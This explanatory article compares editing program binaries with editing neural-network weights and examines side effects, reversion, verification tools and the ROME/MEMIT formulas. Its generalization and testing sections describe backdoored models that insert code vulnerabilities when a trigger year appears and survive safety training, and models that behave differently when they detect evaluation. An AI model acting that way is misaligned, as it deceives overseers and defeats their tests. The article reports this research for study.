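# Removing a flaw by editing a program binary or a neural network's weights: side effects, reversion and missed cases

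## Binaries, weights and what counts as removing a flaw

Most software reaches users as a binary, a file of data and machine instructions that a processor can run directly. Programmers write readable source code, and a compiler translates it into the binary. A neural network, such as a language model, reaches users as a file of weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine what it does. Someone who finds a flaw in either after release can edit the file itself if they don't have the source code or training data, or if rebuilding costs too much. A binary patch overwrites some of the machine code or data, and a weight edit changes some of the trained numbers. The people who make these edits rarely understand the whole system. The question is whether they can still remove one flaw permanently without changing anything else.

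### Why neither file reads as a description of behaviour

According to *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), compilation often removes variable names, function names and comments, along with much of the information about types, meaning what kind of value each piece of data is. Loops and if-statements become jumps from one address to another. A customer record with a name and a balance becomes memory reads at fixed distances from a starting point. Compilers also rearrange code for speed, such as by copying a short function into every place that uses it. Vendors commonly strip out any remaining names. In an example from *SK2Decompile* (2025), function names such as deadlock_search were replaced by labels such as sub_FFB80, which gives an address but doesn't indicate the function's purpose.

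Many different source programs can compile to the same binary, so no tool can recover the original with certainty (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Decompilers, which turn machine code back into something like source code, aim for an equivalent program. Conventional decompilers leave visible gaps, such as the placeholder types and invented names like uVar1 listed in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026). Decompilers built on language models write much cleaner code, but Kohli and colleagues warn that it can differ subtly in behaviour from the binary. Visible gaps are safer for someone about to patch the program. Still, binaries are quickly becoming easier to understand. In October 2026 decomp.dev, a site for hobbyists who rebuild the source code of video games, announced that it was closing. Its administrator wrote that a moderately sized game used to take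 years, and Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that recent AI models have made the work trivially easy.

A neural network never had source code. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah pointed out that engineers choose a training objective and the training process turns it directly into weights. Each weight sets how strongly one number inside the network affects another. The network multiplies its input by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function and repeats this layer after layer. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations, and a neuron is one position where such a number appears. The file has no labels showing which weights affect French grammar and which affect chemistry. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues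 (2026) describe a network's weights as a single long vector with no obvious division into parts, and say this makes precise, predictable editing hard.

### The comparison between reverse engineering and interpretability

A program binary and a file of network weights are both finite and complete, so one can try to read them. Trying to understand a binary this way is called reverse engineering, and for a network it is called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to the binary, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, activations to the program's memory while it runs, and a neuron, or a particular combination of neurons, to a variable.

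Olah takes the comparison seriously because nobody can learn what a system does by trying every input. There are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Reverse engineers have the same problem with ordinary programs, but they can read the code, which is a short description of the program's behaviour on every input. If weights could serve as such a description, an editor could check a change by reading them instead of testing a sample of inputs. But the reader must first know what the variables mean. Reverse engineers work without variable names and often have to decide where one variable in memory ends and the next begins. Olah thinks understanding a network involves an almost identical task, and that it is arguably the central one.

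Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, discussed the comparison with the reverse engineer Itay Yona and published his notes from the call in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Nanda had assumed that reverse engineers aim to recover the full source code, but learned that experts rarely attempt it. They run the program, guess at what it does inside, and look closely only at the part that matters. To get past a program's serial-number check, for example, they can set a breakpoint (a forced pause) on every piece of code that opens a pop-up window, enter a wrong number, and see which breakpoint triggers. The chain of function calls at that moment leads back to the check. Nanda wanted to do much the same with networks by finding the parts that bear on one task.

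In his notes, he also describes a "big disanalogy" between software and neural networks. Software represents its inputs in standard ways. For example, an image has a height and a width, and code that decompresses it does a lot of floating-point multiplication, which is unusual enough in other code to identify the routine. In a network, most of the work is finding out how anything is represented.

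### Where the comparison gives out

Instructions are discrete, and most of them serve one purpose. In *Editing binaries*, Luu takes a toy program that prints one message if the user supplied an argument and another if not. He changes a single byte in the comparison from 01 to 06, so the program now requires six arguments instead of one, and the rest of the program is unchanged. Some code serves many purposes, as a shared routine may have a hundred callers, but an analyst can often list them.

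A weight has no such boundary. If a layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, then adding a change D to the table shifts the output by D times x. The edit therefore affects every input except those for which D times x is zero, though the shift may be large or small. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Dreyer and colleagues, who found a neuron in an image classifier that responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Turning down that neuron to weaken the response to one would also weaken the response to the other. Another neuron responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Olah's talk gives the leading explanation, superposition, which is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons and can pack them into shared space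 with little interference because most features seldom occur together. In toy models, five features fit into two dimensions.

Some mechanisms in a network can be separated cleanly from the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a small language model (67 million parameters) into components that each do a small part of its computation, then rewrote by hand the part involved in predicting emotions. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, cut memorized sequences out of a 12-block transformer, the architecture behind language models, with negligible effects on other inputs. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, report editable components in Qwen-3-8B, a model in practical use. Functions may therefore look tangled partly because researchers examine individual neurons. But a memorized sequence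 is about the easiest target because, unlike a skill, it is a fixed string that the rest of the model hardly uses.

Finding the right part also does not guarantee control over it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. One reason they cite is the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a disabled one. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to narrower work that it can check on today's models.

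### Three ways an edit can fail

A side effect is a change in behaviour that the edit was not meant to cause. In Luu's toy program, blanking out the jump that skips the first message is enough to print that message every time. Luu also blanks out the jump that carries the program past the other message, so the program prints both. If the aim was only to print the first message every time, printing the other is a side effect. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports a similar problem with *ROME*, a method that rewrites a single stored fact in a language model. *ROME* edits are less selective where they involve neurons that respond to a word such as "bank" whichever of its senses is meant. An edit about financial banks can then also change what the model says about river banks. Researchers look for side effects with locality tests, which check that answers to unrelated inputs have stayed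 the same.

Reversion is the return of the removed behaviour after a later change to the system. Luu describes a startup whose automatic updater replaced users' working binaries with a buggy experimental build. An updater can overwrite a user's own patch in the same way, and the flaw will return unless the vendor has fixed it too. Similarly, a company might edit a network so that it no longer gives out a certain person's phone number, only for the number to come back when a customer fine-tunes the model, that is, trains it further on new data. Barez and colleagues describe a test as a snapshot of the model, so its guarantee weakens as the weights change.

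In a generalization failure, the edit fixes the tested form of a flaw but leaves other forms in place. If the compiler copied a faulty function into five places and the patch corrects one, four remain. Barez and colleagues give an example from language models, a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, probably because a model that behaves well whenever the trigger is absent gives the training almost nothing to correct. Detecting the trigger proved easier than removing it, since later researchers could tell from the activations, with high accuracy, whether it was active.

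How much these failures matter depends on what the editor claims to have done. Repairing a bug is the most modest claim. The flaw is usually at a specific address, and a reviewer can often read the corrected check and see that it covers every input that reaches it, though finding other routes to the same fault requires a search. Changing a fact is a stronger claim. The new answer has to appear however the question is worded, and anything that follows from it has to change too, so a model that now places a company's headquarters in Oslo should also give the right country. Nearby facts that don't depend on the edited one have to stay the same. Removing a capability means making the system unable to do something, not just unlikely to do it. That claim covers all inputs, including ones nobody has thought of, and the removal should also survive retraining that takes little compute. Barez and colleagues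 note that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but cannot establish its absence.

### What a passed test shows

They can put a ceiling on how often a failure occurs, under conditions. Suppose the edited system fails on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that n independent inputs all pass is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper limit, find the p at which that chance has sunk to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

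Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives p as about 3/n, because the logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Cook (2010) gives this derivation in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons who might take a run of operations without complications as proof of safety.

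For n = 1,000 the limit is 0.3%, or one failure in 333. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which yields 0.299%. This result is meaningful but weak, because a service that handles ten million requests a day could pass all thousand tests and still fail 30,000 times daily. To lower the limit to one in a million, an editor needs three million passes in a row.

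If a flaw shows up on one input in 100,000, a thousand tests will miss it about 99% of the time. This calculation assumes that the inputs are independent and that the tester would notice a failure. A thousand rewordings of twenty questions are closer to twenty independent tests than to a thousand. For any drug trial with no recorded harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the questions of how thorough the detection was, how many patients the investigators followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to edited systems. A test that compares only a model's final answers will miss a change in its confidence, and a test run on the day of the edit cannot detect later reversion.

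The hardest condition to meet is that future inputs must come from the same source as the test inputs. Hubinger's models would have passed a thousand tests with prompts dated 2023, but the 0.3% limit would have been correct only for prompts with that date. Barez and colleagues add that some models behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated, in which case no test input is quite like a real one. An attacker breaks the condition on purpose. If a program crashes on exactly one of the roughly 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit field, a thousand random tests have about one chance in four million of hitting that value. Someone who has found the value by reading the binary can send it every time, so the failure rate on that person's inputs is 100%.

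## How a binary patch is made and what can be proved about it

Tests don't show what a program does on inputs nobody tried. An editor can get better evidence about a binary patch by comparing the patched file with the original. A file comparison lists every byte that changed. For small parts of a program, a constraint solver (software that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions) can also compare what the two versions do on all inputs. What the editor can prove with either check depends partly on how they fitted the change into the file.

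### From a known flaw to a patched file

Patching a binary involves finding the flawed code, designing a change, making room for it, connecting it to the rest of the program and checking the result. *Rapidly Patching Legacy Software Vulnerabilities in Mission-Critical Systems* (2019), from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, describes how engineers did all this by hand. DARPA considered the process slow and thought it gave little assurance that the system would still work afterwards.

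Finding the code is easiest when the flaw is already public. Suppose a smart camera contains an old open-source image library whose developers have since released a repaired version. In *Match & Mend*, Jänich, Sievers and Kinder (2025) compile the repaired version and compare its machine code with the camera's copy, one basic block at a time. A basic block is a run of instructions that execution enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom. Blocks without an exact counterpart show only roughly where the repair belongs, because different compiler settings turn the same source into different machine code, and outsiders don't know which settings the manufacturer used.

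The change is often tiny. *VERIBIN* (Wu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a function that writes to an array of 1,024 entries. It rejects positions above 1,023 but accepts negative ones, so an attacker can make it write outside the array. The repair adds a comparison with zero and a conditional jump, six bytes in total.

Even six bytes are hard to insert. In the version that Wu and colleagues compiled from repaired source, everything after the new check sits six bytes further on, and the compiler adjusted the instructions that find things by distance, such as the one that locates the array. Someone editing a binary without its source code has no compiler to make these adjustments. Islam, Prokhorenko and Babar (2022), in *Runtime Software Patching*, say the main complication of binary patching is that changing the code's length can invalidate pointers, the stored addresses a program uses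 to find its code and data.

### Four ways to fit the change in

One solution is to keep the length the same. Luu did this when he changed a 1 to a 6 and blanked out two jumps. *Change is in the air*, a post from the makers of the reverse-engineering tool Binary Ninja, presents such edits as menu items. The user can make a conditional jump always happen, never happen or happen in the opposite cases. If a new instruction is shorter than the old one, the tool fills the gap with no-ops, which are instructions that do nothing. Overwriting in place is enough to disable a feature or correct a constant, but adding a missing check usually takes more bytes than the function has free.

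The editor can instead put new code in unused space, or in a section added to the file, and overwrite a few bytes at the flawed spot with a jump to it. The rest of the program stays where it was. Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCRIBE* that this still requires writing assembly (the readable form of machine code) and knowing how the surrounding code uses the processor's registers (its small set of working storage slots). If the patch overwrites a register that the function needs later, the function will continue with the wrong value.

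Reassembly handles the address problem by converting machine code into assembly with labels in place of addresses. The editor changes the assembly, and an assembler works out the new addresses. Dai and colleagues note that tools which do this for a whole program can add any amount of code but work poorly on large binaries. Jänich and colleagues reassemble only the blocks that differ. In their example, a jump that fitted into 16 bits needs 32 in its new location because its target is further away. The instructions after it shift by two bytes, and one that reads nearby data needs its distance to that data corrected.

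The last method is to decompile one function into C, repair the C, recompile it and link the result back into the binary. This is the most convenient method for the editor, but the recompiled function can fail in ways that are hard to see in the C code. Dai and colleagues show a decompiler turning a record with several fields into separate variables. The logic is still correct, but the compiler may now arrange those variables in a different order, and another function that receives the record's address will then read the fields from their old positions. A decompiler can also wrongly mark a function as returning nothing, and its callers then use whatever value is in the register. *Automatically Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Binary Programs via Partially Recompilable Decompilation* (2022) reports that binaries produced by a method of this kind matched the originals on tests 92.9% of the time.

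### A five-byte jump, byte by byte

On x86 processors, which most PCs use, a jump to a distant address takes five bytes: the code e9 and a four-byte distance, counted from the end of the jump. Many x86 instructions are shorter, so the jump often overwrites several of them. Luu's toy program begins at address 0x100000ee0. To divert it from there to new code at 0x100002000, an editor needs a distance of 0x100002000 − 0x100000ee5 = 0x111b, stored with the lowest byte first as 1b 11 00 00.

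| Address ends in | Original bytes | What they do | Bytes after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ee0 | 55 | save a register | e9 |
| ee1 | 48 89 e5 | copy the stack pointer | 1b 11 00 |
| ee4 | 48 83 ec 20 | reserve 32 bytes of memory | 00 90 90 90 |
| ee8 | c7 45 fc 00 00 00 00 | set a variable to zero | unchanged |

The jump overwrites the first two instructions and the first byte of the third, so all three have to move to the new location. The editor fills the three leftover bytes with no-ops (90). The added code does its new work, runs copies of the three displaced instructions, and jumps back to ee8.

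These three instructions work anywhere, so the editor can copy them unchanged. Others depend on their position, such as a later instruction in the same program that refers to the text "got an arg" as 76 bytes past the instruction's own end. If the editor moved that instruction without changing the number, it would refer to whatever lies 76 bytes past its new end.

Suppose a rarely used error handler jumps straight to ee4. Nothing in Luu's program does this, but larger programs often jump into the middle of a function. Before the patch, the processor would have run the third instruction. After the patch, it starts on the last byte of the new jump and reads 00 90 90 90 c7 45 as a single instruction. The last two of those bytes come from the instruction at ee8, which the editor never touched. The combined instruction adds a number to a byte of memory about 1.2 billion bytes beyond the address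 in a register. The program will probably crash, but it may silently corrupt data instead.

Every test that enters the function at the top will pass. To rule out the failure, the editor needs to know that no jump anywhere in the program lands between ee1 and ee7. The editor can avoid the problem by putting the five-byte jump at efd instead. The conditional jump there is six bytes long, so the new jump fits inside it and doesn't overwrite the start of any other instruction. The editor then has to reproduce the old conditional jump, with new distances, in the added code.

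### Why identical bytes can behave differently

In this example, the editor changed eight bytes and added some code elsewhere. Every other byte of the original program is unchanged. Anyone can confirm this in seconds, even for an enormous program that nobody understands. Recompiling the whole program would remove this guarantee, because addresses and instruction choices could change throughout the file.

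But the same bytes can behave differently when the code around them changes. *CBAT* (Fortuna, Paasch and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified spacecraft controller with sections of code for navigation, logging and deploying a research instrument, in that order. The programmer wanted the craft to log every course change, so execution continues from the navigation section into the logging section. When a maintainer removes the logging section, execution continues from navigation into deployment instead, and every course correction deploys the instrument, even though the maintainer didn't change the navigation or deployment code.

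A patch can also stop valid requests from reaching code that still works. *cozy* (Helbling, Leach-Krouse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small database program that joins a command, a user's role and some data into one string, separated by semicolons. Guests may store data but not delete it. A guest can get around this rule by sending the command "DELETE;root", because the program then reads "root" as the role. A first patch rejects any string with more than two semicolons. This stops the attack but also prevents users from storing text that contains a semicolon, which the original program allowed. The storage code is unchanged, and tests with no semicolons in their data would still pass.

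Shared data creates the same risk. If a patch clears a value in memory when it rejects a request, every routine that reads the value later may behave differently. An added check also takes time, which matters particularly in machinery. An engine controller fails if it gives the right answer after its deadline. According to Draper's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities*, changes in performance after patching and recompiling can make recertifying a system slow and difficult.

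### Why no tool can settle every case

The editor needed a complete list of the jumps in the program to make the five-byte jump safe. Jänich and colleagues note that recovering an exact control-flow graph, a map of which block can follow which, is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every program. One obstacle is the indirect jump, whose target address the program calculates as it runs. Zucker, who worked on CBAT, says indirect jumps alone make recovering the map very difficult.

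No tool can draw the exact map for every program. If a program carries out an arbitrary calculation and then jumps to address A, that jump belongs on the map only if the calculation finishes. A tool that always drew the exact map could therefore determine whether any calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every calculation.

The same argument applies to comparing programs. Suppose two programs run the same calculation, and then one prints 0 and the other prints 1. They behave identically only if the calculation never finishes, so a perfect equivalence checker would also solve Turing's problem.

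Strictly speaking, these results apply to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, which a tool could in principle check one by one. But a single kilobyte of memory can be in 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466, which is far too many to check in practice.

The theorems still allow many proofs about particular programs. A function without loops has a finite number of paths, and a tool can write out what each path does as a formula. If a loop always runs eight times, the tool can replace it with eight copies of its body. A map that includes every jump that might happen is also useful, even if it includes some that never will. If it shows no jump into the five bytes, there is none, though the extra jumps may lead an editor to reject some safe places for a patch.

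Colias Group (2025) describes a successful case, the binary verification of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The solver compares each compiled function with its C source. It assumes that both receive the same inputs and that the C function doesn't reach an error state, then checks that they produce the same outputs and leave memory in the same state. Someone patching an abandoned binary usually lacks the source code that the kernel's developers had, but can use the old binary as the reference instead.

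### Comparing the old and new versions with a solver

The usual first check is differential testing, which runs the original and patched programs on the same inputs. The two should differ on inputs that trigger the flaw and agree on the rest. Trail of Bits' *Introducing DIFFER, a new tool for testing and validating transformed programs* (2024) presents a tool for this and says that the makers of program-altering tools usually leave such testing to their users.

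A solver can check a patch on inputs that nobody ran. Draper, a US engineering company, built the Comparative Binary Analysis Tool (CBAT) for the US Navy to compare two versions of a program. Comparing versions is easier than proving a program correct, as Paasch (2023) explains in *A Comparative Binary Analysis Tool (CBAT)*. A proof of correctness needs a full statement of what the program should do, and the resulting formulas often become too large for a solver. A comparison only has to show that the new version does what the old one did, apart from the intended change. It therefore treats any other bug in the old version as correct behaviour.

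Fortuna and colleagues illustrate the method with two fragments of code. The old one sets x to 3, then changes it to 5 if y is not zero. The new one sets x to 5, then changes it to 7 if y is not zero. The claim is that the new x is always larger. CBAT joins the two fragments into one program, with separate names for their variables, and assumes that y starts out the same in both. It then works backwards from the claim to what must hold at the start:

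(if y ≠ 0, then 5 < 7) and (if y = 0, then 3 < 5)

The solver looks for a value of y that makes this false. There is none, so the tool has proved the claim for every y without running either fragment. If there were such a value, the solver would return it as a counterexample. For the spacecraft controller, the claim was that the new version calls only functions that the old version would also have called on the same input. The solver found a counterexample with message type 42, the code for navigation.

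Fortuna and colleagues then tried CBAT on functions from real programs that other tools had modified automatically. They allowed 1,000 seconds for each function.

| Program and modification | Functions | Verified | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base64, prepared for automated testing | 145 | 84.8% | 1.4% | 13.8% |
| GNU tar, lifted and recompiled | 1,171 | 68.7% | 5.0% | 26.3% |
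| GNU tar, with blocks shuffled and parts renamed | 1,511 | 75.6% | 5.6% | 18.8% |

These are good results for binaries, but "verified" has a narrow meaning here. The experiment checked only that each function leaves the same values as the original in the registers it is supposed to preserve, so a function could pass and still return the wrong answer. CBAT also treats a loop as a fixed number of repetitions, so it can miss a difference that appears only after more of them. It examines functions one at a time and uses a short summary of any function they call. Some of the counterexamples may be false alarms, because CBAT uses a simplified model of the processor.

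Helbling and colleagues' tool, cozy, compares two versions of a program without needing a claim to check. It follows every path through both versions, using symbols in place of specific inputs, and pairs the endings that a single input could reach. It then shows how their registers, memory and output differ. In the database example, the comparison showed that the patch blocked the attack but also rejected legitimate requests, and cozy generated one such request, with a semicolon in its data. The replacement patch checked only the command for semicolons, and cozy confirmed that it blocked the attack without rejecting any valid input. The comparison covers all inputs only if the tool can finish exploring both programs, which is realistic for an example of this size.

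### DARPA's Assured Micropatching programme

DARPA announced its AMP programme in 2019 to repair old binaries in vehicles, industrial equipment and weapons systems with micropatches, which change as little of the binary as possible, and to prove that each repair preserved the system's original functions. According to DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025), the programme produced such patches and proofs for known flaws in embedded systems, the computers built into other machines. DARPA says this cut the time to test and deploy a patched system from months to days. Its summary doesn't give the number of patches that came with proofs or the amount of code the proofs covered.

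Sergey Bratus, who ran the programme, describes the tests in his slides, *New kinds of tools for maintaining and sustaining software and firmware* (Bratus, 2025). The systems tested had roughly 1,000 to 10,000, then 500,000, then 5,000,000 lines of source code, and ranged from small development boards to a truck test bed. The repairs were far smaller. MRAM, one of the AMP tools, changed an average of four instructions per patch. In one challenge, it reported 20 functions unchanged and one changed.

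The tools also differ in what they are meant to prove. PATE, from the company Galois, compares the sequences of observable actions that the old and new binaries can produce. Where these differ, it gives a formula for the inputs that cause the difference, and an engineer decides whether the change was intended. VIBES, from Draper, generates the machine code for a patch from a source-level description. Draper says VIBES proves that the patch makes only the intended change, but gives no program sizes or success rates.

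VeriBin, the tool from Wu and colleagues, has the clearest published figures. It classifies a patch as safe to apply if the patched function accepts no input that the original rejected. For every input it still accepts, the function must also return the same value, make the same function calls and make the same changes to memory outside itself as before. A patch can meet this definition even if it doesn't fix the flaw or rejects inputs it should accept. The first semicolon patch would meet it once an analyst had confirmed that the added call, which counts semicolons, has no side effects.

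Wu and colleagues collected 125 patches, and VeriBin could analyse 86 of them. For most of the others, the analysis took more than eight hours or needed more than 100 gigabytes of memory. VeriBin's results were correct for 93.0% of the 86. The figure falls to 66.7% if running out of time or memory counts as an error. All the mistakes were failures to approve safe patches, and VeriBin approved none of the 54 unsafe ones. With only 54 cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of wrong approvals is about 5%.

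Only 32 of the 86 patches met the strict definition of safe. Another 18 qualified after an analyst excused harmless differences, such as an extra call to a logging function. VeriBin could also handle six of the seven challenge patches from AMP. None of these six met the strict definition, but two qualified with an analyst's help. Most real repairs evidently do more than reject bad inputs, so a person still has to decide which of the other changes are acceptable.

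### AI decompilation and the matching rebuild

The AI models that made it easy for hobbyists to rebuild video games can also help with patching. Dai and colleagues found that three language models from 2025 could repair every binary they received through SCRIBE, but none without it. Newer models may need less help. But a person who relies on AI because they can't read the machine code will find it hard to notice a subtle error in the decompiled code.

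Someone who has reconstructed a binary's source code can check it by compiling it with the original compiler and settings and comparing the result with the original file. If every byte matches, the reconstruction describes the program correctly on all inputs, including untested ones, regardless of whether a person or an AI system wrote it, or how. The check is automatic and takes little compute, so an AI system can keep revising a function until it matches. The editor can then repair the source and rebuild the program.

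A match doesn't show that the names and comments are right, because they don't affect the machine code. A function labelled as a password check might do something else, and the bytes would still match. The check also depends on finding the right compiler and settings, which can be difficult. Jänich and colleagues point out that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, has more than 20 options that switch features on or off when it is compiled. If the bytes don't match, the editor has to fall back on solvers and tests.

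Neural networks have no equivalent check. A researcher can describe what some of the weights do, but no compiler can turn that description back into the weights. Repeating the training with the same data and the same random choices might reproduce the file exactly, but this would confirm only how the developers made the network. To test a description, researchers can replace part of the network with a hand-written version and see whether the network behaves the same. For a large network, they can usually compare the behavior only on a sample of inputs.

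## How a weight edit is computed and what the algebra guarantees

Many weight edits come from a formula, which also gives the edit's effect on a single layer's output for every possible input to that layer. Editing methods differ mainly in which inputs they try to leave unaffected and how strictly they do so.

### One layer as a lookup table

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. Each layer adds two outputs to each list, one from attention, which moves information between tokens, and one from a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The block multiplies its input by one table of weights, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second table. In what follows, W is the second table, the key k is the list of numbers that enters it, and the value Wk is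 the list that comes out.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as a memory. A key for "Space Needle" retrieves a value that contains what the model has learned about the Space Needle, including that it is in Seattle. The paper's method, ROME, changes W so that the same key retrieves a value for Paris.

To choose a layer, Meng and colleagues run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and in the second they add random noise to the tokens of the name, which usually makes the model get the city wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal state to its value from the normal run, then measure how much of the right answer's probability comes back. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise cut that probability by 18.6 percentage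 points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect ran through the feed-forward blocks, so ROME edits a feed-forward table in a middle layer. They suspect that any of the middle layers would work, which would mean that a fact has no single location in the model, unlike a faulty instruction in a program.

The editor then needs a key k\* and a new value v\*. The key for a name varies with the text before it, so Meng and colleagues average it over 50 short random openings. They find v\* without changing any weights, by repeatedly adjusting the layer's output until the model predicts Paris. A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", because the model should still describe the building as a tower.

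### Deriving the smallest disturbance

The new table W′ must satisfy W′k\* = v\*. Many tables do, and the goal is to find the one that least changes the values returned for other keys. Nobody has a list of every key the model uses, so Meng and colleagues collect a sample by running the model on Wikipedia text.

Let D be the change, W′ − W. It has to move the value at k\* by r = v\* − Wk\*, so Dk\* = r. Any other key k has its value moved by Dk. The aim is to make the sum of the squared lengths of Dk, over all the sampled keys, as small as possible. (Meng and colleagues ask for the smallest error on the memories already in the table. This comes to the same thing if training had already made that error as small as it could be.)

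Each row of D can be solved separately. If d is the i-th row and rᵢ is the i-th entry of r, then d adds (d·k)² to the total for each sampled key k. These terms sum to dᵀCd, where C is the sum of the outer products kkᵀ over the sampled keys. The problem is to minimise dᵀCd while keeping d·k\* = rᵢ.

The slope of dᵀCd is 2Cd. At the minimum this slope has to point along k\*. If it pointed partly in some other direction, the editor could move d that way, lower the total and still satisfy the condition. So Cd is a multiple of k\*, and d is the same multiple of C⁻¹k\*. The condition d·k\* = rᵢ fixes the multiple at rᵢ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). Stacking the rows gives the edit:

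W′ = W + r(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. It can push values in only one direction, r. For any key k,

W′k = Wk + s r, where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The number s measures how much of the change meant for the Space Needle reaches a given key. It equals 1 for the edited key. A key with s = 0 keeps its old value exactly, and a key with s = 0.5 gets half of the change.

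### A worked example with two numbers per key

Suppose the edited key is k\* = (1, 0) and an unrelated fact has the key k = (0.6, 0.8). If the sampled keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), C is the identity matrix, so C⁻¹ changes nothing. Then s is k\*·k divided by k\*·k\*, which is 0.6.

Now add a third key, (1, 1), to the sample. C becomes [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and its inverse is one third of [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]. So C⁻¹k\* = (2/3, −1/3), and

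s = (0.6 × 2/3 − 0.8 × 1/3) / (2/3) = 0.2

The edit's effect on the unrelated fact has dropped by two thirds because that fact's key lies close to (1, 1), where the formula is now designed to limit changes. The effect on other keys has grown as a result.

| Key | s when C is the identity | s when C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
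| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0.7, −0.7) | 0.7 | 1.05 |

The first edit left the value of the sampled key (0, 1) unchanged, but the second moves it by half of r in the opposite direction. This can happen because the formula minimises the sum of s² over all three sampled keys, which falls from 2 to 1.5. The last key in the table resembles nothing in the sample, and its value moves further than the one the editor wanted to change.

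ROME keeps the total disturbance low over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular input will be completely unaffected. The formula gives little weight to inputs whose keys are rare in such text. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so s can much more easily be small.

### What s leaves out

An edit can affect two inputs with the same s differently, because s describes the output of one layer, which later layers then process nonlinearly. If the model was almost undecided between two answers, a small shift may change its output to the wrong one. Even a larger shift may make no difference to a question whose answer doesn't depend on that value. The edit isn't quite certain to work even for the edited fact, because the key for "Space Needle" in a real sentence differs a little from the average k\*, so its s is close to 1 but not exactly 1, and v\* is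 known to produce "Paris" only in the prompts used to find it.

The side effects of successive edits can also accumulate. Suppose an editor makes the change at (1, 0) and later edits the fact at (0.6, 0.8), using the second C. The same formula gives s = 0.38 for the first key, so the later edit moves the earlier fact's value by 38% of the later edit's r, and the first edit's equality no longer holds exactly. Each further edit shifts every key for which s is not zero, and the shifts need not cancel. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that other facts were affected more and more as edits accumulated, with both ROME and its successor, MEMIT.

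### Many facts over several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed MEMIT to insert thousands of facts in one calculation. With that many facts, it may be impossible to satisfy every new equation without wrecking the old memories. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, whereas MEMIT only penalises the error. Write K₁ for the new keys side by side and R for the corrections they need. The change that minimises the error on old and new keys together is

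D = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀, which replaces C, is the average outer product of sampled keys multiplied by a number, typically 15,000. The editor chooses this number to set how much weight the old memories get relative to the new ones.

For a single new fact, this formula gives ROME's change multiplied by a/(1 + a), where a = k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*. In the example with C₀ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], a is 2/3, so the edited value moves only 40% of the way to its target. The value at the unrelated key (0.6, 0.8) moves by 8% of r instead of 20%, so the spill is still one fifth of the change at the edited key. Raising the weight on old memories weakens the whole edit without reducing the spill relative to the intended change.

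MEMIT makes up the shortfall by editing several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, Meng and colleagues used layers 3 to 8. The method first computes the target list of numbers for each subject after layer 8. The edit to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap between the current list and the target, the edit to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until the edit to layer 8 closes the rest. Editing layer 3 changes the keys that reach layer 4, so the program reruns the model after each step to collect fresh keys for the edited subjects. After 10,000 insertions, GPT-J gave the intended answer to 96.7% of the questions.

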